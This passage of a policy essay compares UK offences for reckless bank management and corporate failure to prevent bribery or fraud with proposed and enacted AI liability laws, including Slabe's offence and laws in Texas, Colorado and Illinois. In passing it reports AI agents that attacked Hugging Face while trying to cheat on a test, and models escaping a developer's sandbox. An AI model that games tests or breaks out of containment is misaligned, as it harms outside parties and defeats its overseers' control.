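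The part of the Act that contains the section 36 offence, *Conduct of persons working in financial services sector*, also limits who can bring charges. In England and Wales, only the PRA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a Secretary of State or the Director of Public Prosecutions can start a prosecution, unless the Director consents to someone else doing so. The Treasury can restrict the two regulators' power to prosecute. A careful banker therefore has less to fear from an eccentric prosecutor than an AI developer would under the Hawley–Murphy bill, which would involve fifty states. But the regulators may be reluctant to prosecute over a bank that failed under their own supervision.

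### Why Parliament created it

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards proposed the offence. Parliament had set up this committee of MPs and peers after banks were found to have rigged LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. Its chairman, Andrew Tyrie, told the Commons that he had lost count of the witnesses from failed institutions who refused to take personal responsibility. He said the existing system for approving bank executives had become a "box-ticking exercise" and had apparently found the Co-op Bank's recently departed chairman fit to run a bank.

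In *Changing banking for good* (2013), the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards argued that the risk of prison "would give pause for thought" to senior bankers. It saw little use in an offence punishable only by a fine, since regulators could already impose large fines on a lower burden of proof. It wanted the offence to apply only to designated senior people, so that they would have no doubt that they could be liable. It also warned prosecutors against using the offence mainly on small firms, where responsibility is easier to prove but the harm is much lower.

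The Commission was concerned that a possible criminal trial could delay publication of what went wrong. It therefore recommended that the authorities decide whether to prosecute a bank's managers within twelve months of a successful civil case against the bank. Section 36 does not include this deadline.

The government's 2012 consultation also covered less demanding offences based on strict liability, negligence or incompetence, although the government preferred recklessness. HM Treasury's *The Government's response to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* (2013) records that a clear majority of those who commented opposed any criminal sanction, and some feared that it would deter people from becoming bank directors. Those who discussed the wording generally favoured recklessness. Parliament enacted a narrower offence than the Commission had proposed. The Commission wanted an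 offence of reckless misconduct in managing a bank and gave a bank's failure as an example of a case serious enough to prosecute, whereas section 36 applies only if the bank fails.

### Why there seem to have been no prosecutions

As of late 2026, prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone under section 36. In Parallel Parliament's transcript of the 2013 debate, Javid hopes that nobody will have to use the sanction because it will deter recklessness, while Emily Thornberry, a Labour MP, predicts that nobody will use it because the offence is so hard to prove. We can't tell from the absence of prosecutions which of them was right.

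The lack of prosecutions is probably due mostly to a lack of suitable cases. The offence doesn't cover decisions made before it took effect, which rules out the bank collapses of 2008, and few of the firms it covers have failed since 2016. The best-known failure was in March 2023, when the Bank of England used its rescue powers to sell the British subsidiary of Silicon Valley Bank to HSBC. That counts as a failure under the Act, but the trouble began with the American parent, and no British manager's decision stands out as the cause.

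A decade without a reckless bank failure is also weak evidence of deterrence. Suppose that, without the offence, such failures would occur at random in Britain, averaging one every ten years. The chance of a decade with none would still be about 37%. Over the same period, banks had to meet stricter capital rules, and large ones had to separate ordinary deposits from investment banking, so these changes could also explain a fall in failures.

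Thornberry asked whether a banker who wasn't afraid of wrecking her bank, and perhaps the whole financial system, would be afraid of prosecution. Javid replied that both would deter her. The figures from the earlier worked example suggest that fear of prosecution may add little. The reckless leader in that example gained 6 from his gamble and would lose 100 from a conviction. If he sees a 5% chance that a takeover will sink the bank, and a 50% chance of conviction if it does, his expected loss is 2.5, so he goes ahead. The offence stops him only if he puts the chance of failure above 12%. A careful director who sees a 1% chance of failure, and a 5% chance of being wrongly convicted if it happens, has an expected loss of 0.05, so with these numbers section 36 causes almost no overdeterrence.

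Many lawyers think the offence is too narrow to use. Cornerstone Barristers' *Reckless bankers to face possible prosecution* (2018) calls the chances of a conviction "somewhat remote". City A.M.'s opinion piece *Jail bankers for failure* (2016), published on the day the offence took effect, calls it an "unworkable paper tiger". Doyle, in *The Reckless Senior Banker*, is more cautious and leaves open whether it will hold anyone to account. No court has tested the offence, so these are predictions, but there are good reasons for them. A paper on the FCA's website cites the Director of the Serious Fraud Office's observation that incriminating emails tend to stop somewhere in middle management. Without such evidence, a prosecutor will struggle to prove what the people at the top knew. Causation would be hard to prove too. In a general crisis, the defence can argue that the bank failed because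 the markets collapsed, not because of the manager's decision.

Thornberry asked whether the offence would have caught Fred Goodwin, who ran RBS until its rescue. Javid said that was possible, but that the question was difficult to answer. His own example of a guilty board was one that destroys its bank by approving an acquisition without proper due diligence or by deliberately ignoring certain risks. That sounds a lot like RBS's purchase of parts of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in 2007. It was fair for Javid not to judge a past case without all the facts, but it is a bad sign that the minister promoting the offence couldn't say whether it would have covered the best-known example of the problem.

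The historian James Taylor points out that reckless bankers have been convicted under Victorian laws against publishing false information to shareholders, and that such fraud is easier to prove than recklessness. He doubts that the new offence was viable or necessary. However, the Victorian laws don't cover a banker who takes reckless risks but tells shareholders the truth about them.

### The duty to take reasonable steps

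The Senior Managers Regime began on the same day as the offence. Firms must document what each senior manager is responsible for, and the regulators approve each appointment. If the firm breaks a regulatory rule in a manager's area, the regulators can act against her for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it, even if she did not know about the risk and the bank did not fail. This is close to a negligence standard, with regulatory penalties such as fines and bans instead of prison.

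The 2013 Act originally required managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps. This reversed burden of proof never applied to the section 36 offence, but it was the most controversial part of the new regime. CMS's *Investigations and enforcement column* (2015) reports that many people found it hard to reconcile with English legal principles. The government replaced the reversed burden in October 2015, five months before it was due to take effect. Under the present duty, the regulators must prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps.

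The official explanation in HM Treasury's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2015) was mainly about small firms. The government had decided to extend the regime from banking to the whole financial industry, including about 42,000 consumer credit firms, and it thought the reversed burden would be disproportionate for most firms. Credit unions, for example, often have volunteers in senior roles. But this doesn't explain why the roughly 3,100 senior managers at banks and the larger investment firms needed the same relief, and the government gave little reason for it beyond wanting one consistent rule.

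Fear of losing talent probably mattered too. A recruiter told City A.M. that the original plan would "undoubtedly" have put people off joining boards, and that dropping it "greatly reduces the chilling effect" (City A.M.'s *Treasury's U-turn plugs brain drain fears*). This is some evidence of overdeterrence, although a recruiter of executives isn't neutral. Critics wanted the government to try the reversed burden for at least a few years, according to Mondaq's *Relief For Senior Managers*, and doing so would have produced better evidence than anyone has now.

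City A.M.'s *Treasury backs down on controversial guilty until proven innocent rule for bankers* reports that the Bank of England said the change made little difference. That is nearly right in principle, because regulatory cases are decided by which side's account is more likely, so moving the burden of proof changes the result only when the evidence is evenly balanced. But whoever bears the burden needs the documents, and a manager who has left the bank may not be able to get them. Respondents to the 2012 consultation had raised the same problem about a related proposal to presume the directors of failed banks unfit for another senior post.

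There is little evidence on how managers' behaviour changed, and most of it is opinion. In an evaluation published in December 2020, the PRA reported that most firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved individual behaviour, but firms have a reason to tell their supervisor that its rules work. Industry feedback to the government's 2023 call for evidence was more critical. TLT's *SM&CR reform* reports complaints that several of the statutory requirements added paperwork without meaningfully improving governance or conduct, though firms also have a reason to complain about paperwork. The government now wants to halve the regime's burden, and a bill to make the necessary changes had its first reading in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026, according to HSF Kramer. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* proposes requiring advance approval for fewer posts but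 keeps the principle of individual accountability.

### Applying the offence to an AI release

A legislature could easily adopt a similar list of designated managers for AI. If each frontier developer had to name the person responsible for release decisions, that person would know from the start that she could be liable, and a prosecutor would have less trouble working out whom to charge.

The awareness condition would do little to distinguish careful developers from reckless ones, since thorough testing makes an executive aware of "a risk". The distinction would then depend almost entirely on whether her conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected. A court judging a banker's conduct can draw on long experience of lending and on detailed supervisory rules. But only a handful of companies make frontier AI models, and if they all cut their testing to keep up with one another, a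 defendant can argue that she did what anyone in her position would have done. Regulators would need to publish minimum expectations first. The reasonable-steps duty would depend on them even more, because it applies only after a firm has broken a rule.

An AI offence would need a different condition from bank failure, since an AI company can cause a disaster and remain solvent. A statute could specify a number of deaths or an amount of damage. The prospect of prison might add more deterrence for AI leaders than for bankers, since a manager whose bank fails already loses her job and probably much of her wealth. But requiring actual harm would still let leaders escape punishment for reckless releases that happen to cause none, and for the worst AI risks a trial afterwards would come far too late. A legislature could punish the reckless release itself, but careful developers would then lose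 the protection of a rule that requires serious harm for a conviction.

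## UK failure-to-prevent offences and a proposed version for AI

Section 36 requires prosecutors to prove what one senior banker knew. Parliament has also created offences that make a company liable for failing to prevent crimes by its employees and agents, even if nobody senior knew about them. The company has a defence if it proves that its procedures for preventing the crime were good enough. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a similar offence for AI systems that cause serious harm. Slabe is a former lawyer who led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences in Australia.

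### How the British offences work

English courts traditionally convicted a company of a crime such as bribery only if a person who represented its "directing mind and will", usually a director, was personally guilty. In a large company, directors can easily remain ignorant of the bribes that win its contracts. Section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, *Failure of commercial organisations to prevent bribery*, gets round this problem. Suppose a sales agent abroad bribes an official to buy a British company's turbines. The prosecution must prove three things:

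1. The agent was associated with the company, which means that he performed services for it.
2. He committed bribery, although no court need have convicted him of it.
3. He intended to win business, or a business advantage, for the company.

The company is then guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had "adequate procedures" designed to prevent such bribes.

Section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* applies the same design to fraud, with a fine as the only penalty. It covers only large organisations, defined as those that meet at least two of three tests: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million and more than 250 employees. The fraudster must intend to benefit the company or one of its clients. Prosecutors don't have to show that managers ordered or knew about the fraud, according to the Home Office's *Offence of failure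 to prevent fraud introduced by ECCTA*.

Both offences require an intended benefit, which narrows them considerably. The Law Commission's *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2022), a review by the body that recommends changes to English law, argued that companies shouldn't have a legal duty to prevent crimes against themselves. An employee who makes false expense claims is cheating his employer, who already has a strong reason to stop him.

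### Why "adequate" became "reasonable"

Under section 199, the company must prove that it had the procedures it was "reasonable in all the circumstances" to expect, or that it was reasonable to have none. Parliament had already used almost the same test in 2017 for an offence of failing to prevent the facilitation of tax evasion.

A jury considers whether procedures were "adequate" only after a bribe has got past them. The law firm Linklaters told the Law Commission that adequacy is therefore "an inherently difficult threshold to meet". But Baroness Bowles recalled in a Lords debate, transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Bribery Act 2010* (2021), that some of those who debated the Bribery Bill had rejected "reasonable in all circumstances" as too high a standard and had regarded "adequate" as a lower one.

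A House of Lords committee reviewed the Act in 2019 and concluded that the two words mean the same thing. It recommended that official guidance make this clear, and it preferred "reasonable" for any new offence because it expresses the intended meaning better. The Ministry of Justice's *Government response to the House of Lords Select Committee* (2019) agreed that a company with reasonable procedures would be very unlikely to lose the defence, but it didn't commit to changing the guidance. Most respondents to the Law Commission's question about defences also preferred "reasonable". Parliament seems to have changed the wording to reassure careful companies, without intending to make the test easier.

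### Skansen and the first jury

Skansen Interiors refurbished offices in and around London and had about 30 employees. In 2013 it won two contracts worth £6 million. Its managing director, Stephen Banks, then paid £10,000 to a project manager at the client's property adviser who had helped it win them. A new chief executive, appointed in January 2014, became suspicious of a further invoice for £29,000, began an investigation and introduced an anti-bribery policy. Banks agreed to follow the policy, but a few days later he tried to pay the invoice. The company stopped the payment, dismissed him, reported the bribes to the police and handed over even its confidential legal advice. Prosecutors still charged the company under section 7, when it was dormant and had no assets.

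Skansen argued that 30 people in one open-plan room didn't need elaborate controls, and that its staff could work out for themselves that they shouldn't pay bribes, according to *The jury is out on compliance* by CMS, a law firm that acted in the case. The company had a system for approving invoices, and a laminated copy of one of its policies on honest dealing hung on the office walls. The jury convicted Skansen on 21 February 2018 (Simmons & Simmons, *First contested UK prosecution for failing to prevent bribery leads to conviction*, 2018). The judge could only give it an absolute discharge, which is a conviction without punishment.

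The managing director paid the bribes and other senior managers helped to disguise them, so this is not a clear case of a careful company being punished. But the prosecution's criticisms were largely about paperwork. Skansen had kept few records of its efforts, hadn't trained its staff or checked that they read the policies, had put nobody in charge of preventing bribery, and had done nothing in response to the 2010 Act. The prosecution contrasted this with the new chief executive, who emailed his policy to everyone and used voting buttons to record their agreement. Yet Banks agreed to that policy and still tried to pay the third bribe. Juries don't give reasons, so other companies couldn't learn from the verdict which criticisms had mattered.

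### Settlements instead of trials

Large companies usually avoid a jury trial by negotiating a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA). Prosecutors charge the company but suspend the case while it pays a penalty and meets other conditions, and a judge must approve the terms. If the company breaks them, prosecutors can restart the case. Clifford Chance's *SFO taking a forceful but flexible approach to enforcement* (2026) reports that the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) has successfully argued this.

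Rolls-Royce received an agreement and a 50% discount on its penalty even though it hadn't reported its own bribery, because the judge thought its later cooperation was extraordinary. Skansen reported itself but was convicted. It was dormant, and prosecutors had decided that an agreement with it would achieve nothing. Their decision is understandable, but a small company comparing the two cases might well decide to keep quiet.

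The most recent deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) is with Ultra Electronics, over its use of agents to pursue public contracts in Oman and Algeria. Trowers & Hamlins' *Early lessons from Ultra Electronics* (2026) reports that the company agreed to pay a £10 million penalty and £4.8 million in costs, eight years after reporting itself. The New Law Journal's *Failure to prevent bribery win for Serious Fraud Office* (2026) counts it as the twelfth DPA since they became available in 2014, and the first in five years. A company that believes its procedures were adequate can refuse to settle, but it may then wait years for a jury to decide whether they were.

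The Lords committee was much more positive about the Act. After 23 sessions of oral evidence and 61 written submissions, it found the Act to be an international gold standard, according to UK Parliament's *Bribery Act 2010 “an exemplary piece of legislation”, say Lords Committee* (2019). But the committee could learn very little about the defence from the courts, since Skansen's was the first contested trial.

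The fraud offence has even less of a record. Before it took effect on 1 September 2025, the SFO's director warned companies that "if they haven't sorted themselves out, we're coming after them", according to the Solicitors Journal's *Failure to prevent fraud*. A year later, Clifford Chance's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026) found no publicised case, which is unsurprising because large fraud investigations take years. The first test of "reasonable" procedures may instead come from the 2017 tax offence. Mayer Brown's *Eye on economic crime* (2025) reports that the tax authority brought its first corporate prosecution under that offence in August 2025, against Bennett Verby, an accountancy firm in Stockport. The compliance training company VinciWorks gives a provisional trial date of 27 September 2027.

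Prosecutors may also need these offences less now. Since 29 June 2026 they have been able to attribute a much wider range of senior managers' crimes to the company, and Clifford Chance expects this route to be easier in many cases. A company charged this way can't use the procedures defence, so its compliance programme protects it from liability for crimes by junior staff and agents but not for crimes by senior managers.

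### What official guidance asks for

Both Acts require a minister to publish guidance on prevention procedures. The two sets of guidance have the same six principles. A company should:

- assess its own risks and keep the assessment up to date
- adopt procedures in proportion to those risks
- have visible commitment from its top managers
- check the people who act for it
- communicate its policies and train its staff
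- monitor the procedures and improve them

Neither Act specifies what weight a court must give the guidance. A company can depart from it and still persuade a jury that its procedures were reasonable, or follow it exactly and still be convicted. The Solicitors Journal notes that the fraud guidance expressly rules out a "safe harbour" for strict compliance.

The Lords committee asked ministers to add more examples and to suggest procedures that would probably give small businesses a good defence. The Ministry of Justice refused because businesses vary so much, and told companies to consult lawyers and compliance professionals instead. The committee itself didn't want the SFO to resume its former practice of advising individual companies. The government's position makes some sense, since companies would be tempted to copy a detailed list without thinking about their own risks. But it also means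 that a careful company never learns in advance whether it has done enough.

This uncertainty worried companies when the Law Commission considered extending the offences to fraud. GC100, a group of senior lawyers at large companies, predicted that a new offence would "add cost but little value". It argued that a company can easily identify where bribery is likely, such as in bids for public contracts, but can't sensibly anticipate every fraud that one of tens of thousands of employees might commit. The Crown Prosecution Service replied that companies would have to do little more than the law already expected of them. A narrow majority of respondents opposed new offences of this type. Section 199 applies only to large organisations, so it at least spares small companies like Skansen.

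### Slabe's offence

Slabe designed his offence to fill the gap that the July attack on Hugging Face exposed, so it doesn't depend on finding a human culprit. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute, and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use, so a laboratory couldn't avoid liability by saying it was only running a test. The defendant would avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from "causing or materially assisting or encouraging such harm".

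| | Bribery, section 7 | Fraud, section 199 | Slabe's AI offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | Anyone who performs services for the company | Employees, agents and others who perform services for a large organisation | An AI system that the company developed and deployed |
| What that conduct must be | Bribery | Fraud | Anything that causes enough harm |
| Intended benefit | To the company | To the company or its client | None |
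| What the company must prove | Adequate procedures | Reasonable procedures, or that it was reasonable to have none | Reasonable precautions and due diligence |

The main advantage is that a court could judge the organisation as a whole. The Law Commission cites a Canadian government example in which three factory employees each turn off one safety system, relying on the other two for protection. None of them may be seriously at fault, but together they have left the factory unprotected. The Law Commission concluded that a company can be negligent in this way even if no individual is. An AI company might make the same mistake if one team relaxed a model's guardrails and another opened a network connection.

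But Slabe removes two requirements that protect companies under the British offences: an underlying crime, such as bribery or fraud, and a guilty person who committed it. A British company therefore has to defend its procedures only after somebody has done something plainly wrong. Under Slabe's proposal, a company would have to defend itself whenever its system had done enough harm. A medical model might save a thousand patients a year and give ten others fatal advice. If the threshold counts deaths without subtracting lives saved, the developer would have to justify itself in a criminal court every year, however good the model is.

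Slabe had good reason to leave out the benefit requirement, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test, not to help OpenAI. Without it, however, a developer could be liable when a stranger misuses its model. The extent of this liability is unclear, because Slabe describes the first element as harm that the system "caused" but later requires the prosecution to prove that the system caused or materially contributed to the harm. A model that gave a criminal some useful information could easily meet the broader test.

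The harm threshold could also exclude the incident that prompted the proposal. Slabe accepts that the damage in July was contained, but wants a criminal court to judge whether OpenAI's precautions were reasonable. A threshold of several deaths or hundreds of millions of dollars would keep that case out of court, while a low one would bring ordinary software failures into the criminal courts.

### Why not treat the AI as an employee?

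Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, proposes instead that the law treat some algorithms as employees. In Oxford Law Blogs' *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* (2019), he warned that companies would become increasingly immune from liability as algorithms replaced employees, because the law identifies a company's misconduct with that of its staff. *Employed Algorithms* later set out his proposal. A company would "employ" an algorithm if it had substantial control over it and got substantial benefits from it, and would be liable for the algorithm's harms as if a human employee had caused them. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, American law already makes a company guilty of crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and for its benefit.

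Slabe gives three reasons for preferring a new offence:

- **Precautions.** *Respondeat superior* attributes the employee's act to the company, so the quality of the company's safeguards doesn't affect its guilt.
- **State of mind.** An AI system has no guilty mind. Diamantis would infer the company's state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, but a pattern may be expensive and difficult to prove.
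- **Fitting the conduct to a crime.** Under Slabe's offence, prosecutors would have to prove only the harm and its connection to the company's system.

The point about precautions is persuasive, at least for anyone who wants to protect careful developers. Under Diamantis's plan, a company with excellent safeguards would be as guilty as a company with none if their systems did the same thing. The Law Commission also rejected *respondeat superior* for England, partly because critics in the United States think it gives prosecutors too much power.

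Proving a state of mind is difficult but may be possible. Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, told the Law Commission that a court could infer a company's intentions from the systems it chooses to operate, including automated ones. The Law Commission liked the idea but doubted that running a system proves the specific knowledge that most offences require.

Slabe's last reason is the weakest from a careful developer's point of view. Fitting an AI system's conduct to an existing crime is hard for prosecutors, but requiring this also limits liability to conduct that the law already prohibits.

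### Why not strict criminal liability?

Slabe is sympathetic to strict liability in civil law, where the aim is compensation, and would also accept it for regulatory breaches such as missing a reporting deadline. He rejects it for serious crimes. A conviction is supposed to express condemnation, and it would express much less if even companies that could prove they did everything right were convicted. Strict liability suits activities such as transporting nuclear waste, where society loses little if some of the activity is deterred. AI has far more beneficial uses, so convicting careful laboratories would deter valuable work. He adds that a strict liability crime would be difficult to pass into law.

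These are good arguments against punishing careful companies, but they also apply, less strongly, to his own offence. He describes it as negligence with the burden of proof reversed, but it doesn't require a gross departure from reasonable care. A company would therefore be guilty after an ordinary lapse, or after no lapse at all if it couldn't prove it had taken reasonable care. A legislature could partly fix this by borrowing the "far below" test from the banking offence.

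### Is it fair to make the company prove its care?

Slabe wants the company to bear the burden of proof because that is "where the evidence sits". British courts have accepted this reasoning in some cases and rejected it in others.

In *R v Lambert* (2001), a man caught carrying a bag of cocaine said he hadn't known it contained drugs. The statute appeared to make him prove this, and he faced up to life in prison. Most of the judges in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, thought that requiring such proof would violate the presumption of innocence. They thought he should only have to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution should then have to disprove his claim.

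In *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004), the House of Lords allowed the law to put the full burden of proving that he was unlikely to drive on a man in charge of a car while over the alcohol limit. He knew far more about this than the prosecution did.

The closest precedent is probably *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002), which concerned an employer's duty to protect people from risks at work. The Court of Appeal held that it was fair to make the employer prove he had done everything reasonably practicable, because he had chosen to run a business that created risks, knew what precautions he had taken, and faced a fine rather than prison. All of this applies to a frontier developer under Slabe's offence, so a British court would probably uphold the same burden of proof there.

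American courts pay more attention to how the legislature drafts the crime. In *Mullaney v. Wilbur* (1975), the Supreme Court struck down a Maine rule that presumed malice in a killing unless the accused proved he acted in the heat of passion. Two years later, in *Patterson v. New York*, it upheld a law that made a killer prove "extreme emotional disturbance" to reduce murder to manslaughter. New York had defined murder as an intentional killing, and the defence didn't contradict any part of that definition. Justice Powell objected that a legislature could now define murder as merely causing a death and leave the accused to disprove intent.

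Slabe's offence uses the technique Powell feared, because its elements are harm and deployment, and fault is considered only in the defence. That should help it survive under *Patterson*, although the majority acknowledged constitutional limits. The American precedents Slabe cites support his proposal less than he suggests. *Park* left the final burden of proof with the government, and the crime behind TD Bank's 2024 guilty plea required a *willful* failure to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme.

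Whether the reversal is a good idea is a separate question from whether it is lawful. Suppose, with invented figures, that juries try 100 careful companies and 100 careless ones after accidents. They think the precautions were probably unreasonable at 15 of the careful companies and 85 of the careless ones, but they are sure of it at only 2 of the careful companies and 40 of the careless ones.

| Who has the burden | Careful companies convicted | Careless companies convicted |
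|---|---|---|
| The company, on the balance of probabilities | 15 | 85 |
| The prosecution, beyond reasonable doubt | 2 | 40 |

The reversal convicts 45 more careless companies and 13 more careful ones. That may be acceptable when the penalty is a corporate fine, but it would be much harder to defend if the 13 were people going to prison. *Lambert* offers a compromise similar to the rule in *Ruan*. The company must produce its records and explain its precautions, and the prosecution must then disprove the defence. This would bring out the evidence Slabe is worried about without convicting a company because the jury couldn't decide.

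### Reaching individual leaders

A conviction under Slabe's proposed offence would fall on the company. He expects it to also affect officers' careers and reputations, and a court could order the company to withdraw a model or reform its safety programme under supervision. But a leader will probably fear a corporate fine much less than prison. The reckless leader in the earlier worked example gained 6 by skipping the safety work and had a 30% chance of conviction. If the company's conviction harms him by 10 instead of 100, his expected loss is 3, less than his gain, so he goes ahead. The chance of conviction would have to exceed 60% to stop him.

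Convicting individuals has proved difficult in Britain even where the company settles. Companies in the Tesco and Serco groups made deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs), but the courts acquitted every former executive the Serious Fraud Office charged in the two cases. The Lords committee thought the availability of DPAs made it all the more important to prosecute guilty individuals.

British statutes often make a director guilty of the company's offence if she consented to it or connived at it, which roughly means knowing about it and letting it happen. The Bribery Act has such a rule for bribery itself but not for the failure to prevent it. A version for AI could punish an executive who knew that the precautions were inadequate and approved the release anyway. The prosecution would have to prove her knowledge beyond reasonable doubt, even if the company had to prove that it took care.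 Safety law also covers directors whose neglect caused the offence. Under the workplace manslaughter laws that Slabe helped to introduce in Australia, negligent officers can face up to 25 years in prison.

Consent and connivance seems the better rule for AI. It protects an honest executive whose staff made a mistake, but still covers the leaders of most concern, those who know that a model is dangerous. Parliament has drawn a similar distinction between individuals and companies. It abandoned a reversed burden of proof for individual bankers before the rule took effect, but imposed one on companies in 2010, 2017 and 2023.

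### What would a jury count as reasonable?

Experience with safety law is less reassuring than Slabe's belief that a laboratory that took safety seriously enough "would have little to worry about". Squibb, a demolition contractor, stood trial over exposure to asbestos. The Court of Appeal's *R v. Squibb Group Ltd* (2019) records one charge about its own employees and another about other people. According to Crimeline's *Squibb Group Limited* (2019), the jury had to decide on each charge whether the company had proved that it did everything reasonably practicable. The jury convicted Squibb on the first charge and acquitted it on the second, although neither side had distinguished between the steps needed to protect the two groups. The Court of Appeal rejected Squibb's argument that the verdicts were inconsistent. Britain has regulated asbestos for decades, and juries would have much less to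 guide them on how to contain an AI agent.

Following the rest of the industry wouldn't necessarily be enough either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American civil case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm they might have avoided with working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By that reasoning, a jury could find OpenAI's sandbox unreasonable even if every competitor used the same design. This rule stops companies from lowering the standard together, but it also means a careful developer can't rely on common practice.

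A trial about AI could test whether a missing precaution would have mattered, which is an advantage over a trial about bribery. Nobody could rerun 2013 to see whether better training would have stopped Banks, but experts could run the same model in the same sandbox a thousand times, with and without the precaution that the prosecution says was missing, and compare the number of escapes. If the precaution would have cut escapes from 20 to 1 at little cost, the jury would have a solid reason to call its absence unreasonable. If it made no difference, the company would have a good answer to the charge. Such tests would be expensive, and they would have to use only what the company could have known before the release. Tests run for a trial would also come too late to help a developer who wants to know today whether her precautions are sufficient.

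## AI laws that protect developers who follow a recognised standard

A developer could check her precautions today against a recognised, published standard instead of guessing what a jury will think. Legislators in Texas, Colorado, Illinois and Washington have tried to protect AI companies in roughly this way, although some would let the company write the text itself. Their provisions protect mainly against civil claims or civil penalties, not prosecution.

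| | What the developer must follow | Who checks | What it shields against | What defeats the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (in force) | A recognised risk framework, plus an internal review that finds the violation | The attorney general and a court, afterwards | Civil penalties and injunctions | Not following the framework "substantially", or not finding the violation |
| Illinois SB 3444 (a bill) | Its own published safety protocol, plus a report at release | Nobody in advance | Liability for "critical harms" | Causing the harm intentionally or recklessly |
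| RISE Act (a federal bill) | Rules on publishing how the model works and where it fails | Nobody in advance | Civil claims over errors in professional work | Recklessness, wilful misconduct, or a late update that causes harm |

### Texas and Colorado

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in 2024. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* gives the supplement legal effect. Among other things, the Act prohibits developing an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime. Only the attorney general can sue under it, and he must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. The penalty for a violation that can't be fixed is between $80,000 and $200,000.

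DLA Piper (2025) told clients that substantially complying with the NIST supplement is a defence in its own right, but the Act's wording is narrower. A court cannot find a company liable if the company discovers the violation in one of several ways, including an internal review if the company also substantially complies with the supplement or another recognised framework. Following the supplement is therefore no defence under this clause if the company never notices the violation, and it isn't required if the company finds the violation by attacking its own system or through a user's complaint.

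The clause requires a developer only to discover a violation, not to fix it. It also fits badly with the prohibitions, most of which require intent, because a developer who deliberately built a chatbot to encourage suicide would know that without testing it. The clause is probably most useful to a large company where one team has built something that the rest of the company would have forbidden.

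Two other protections in the Act don't depend on following a standard and may matter more. A company isn't liable for somebody else's prohibited use of its system, and the attorney general can't collect a penalty for a system the company hasn't deployed. The second protection would probably cover an internal test like OpenAI's in July.

Colorado went further with a 2024 law that required reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating in important decisions, such as whom to hire. A business using such a system could demonstrate that care by running a risk programme consistent with the NIST framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The state replaced the law before it took effect, so nobody ever relied on this provision in court. The new law starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company,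 delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026)).

Colorado's new AI law drops both the duty of care and the affirmative defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Until 2030, companies get 60 days to cure a violation, though the attorney general can still seek a court order in the meantime. Developers are liable only for uses they intended, advertised or agreed to in a contract. Penalties reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

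Shook, Hardy & Bacon's lawyers think companies will hardly miss the defences, because the remaining duties are much clearer. That seems right for the decisions Colorado's law covers. A company knows whether it has told a rejected applicant that software influenced the decision, so it doesn't need a standard to judge whether it was careful. Colorado's solution wouldn't work for a frontier model that might help someone build a weapon, because nobody can yet write a short list of duties that would prevent that.

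### Protection in return for publishing

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) deals with much larger harms. It defines a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by acting, without meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*.

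A developer earns the protection by publishing a safety protocol, following it until the model's release and publishing a report on the results. The protocol must summarise the tests, danger thresholds and safeguards, and "whether and how" the developer will use outside assessors, so a developer could state that it will use none. The bill sets no minimum for any of these and appoints nobody to read the protocol. The developer may also redact the protocol to protect trade secrets.

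The bill also gives a developer that has written such a protocol two easier ways to qualify for protection. It can agree to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under the EU's AI Act, or sign an agreement that lets a federal agency evaluate its models. Protection under the second option doesn't depend on the results of the evaluation.

The drafting produces some strange results. The developer must have followed its protocol "prior to the release", so it could stop monitoring the model the day after release and apparently keep its protection, unless a court found this reckless. The protection also covers only critical harms, so a developer that met the conditions would be immune if its model killed 100 people but could still face claims if it killed 99 and injured no one else.

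SB 3444 has stalled. The Illinois Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*. In July the governor signed a different bill, SB 315, which made Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The audits start in 2028 and apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

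The RISE Act, U.S. Congress' *S. 2081* (2025), is narrower and better drafted. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced it in June 2025. It covers errors that an AI product makes while a "learned professional", such as a doctor, is using it to serve a client. Suppose a diagnostic model overlooks a dangerous drug interaction, the doctor doesn't notice, and the patient is hurt. The patient could still sue the doctor but not the developer, as long as the developer had published three things:

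- a model card, which describes the training data, the tests, the intended uses and the known limitations
- a model specification, from which it may remove only trade secrets unrelated to safety, with a written reason for each removal
- clear guidance for professionals on where the model fails

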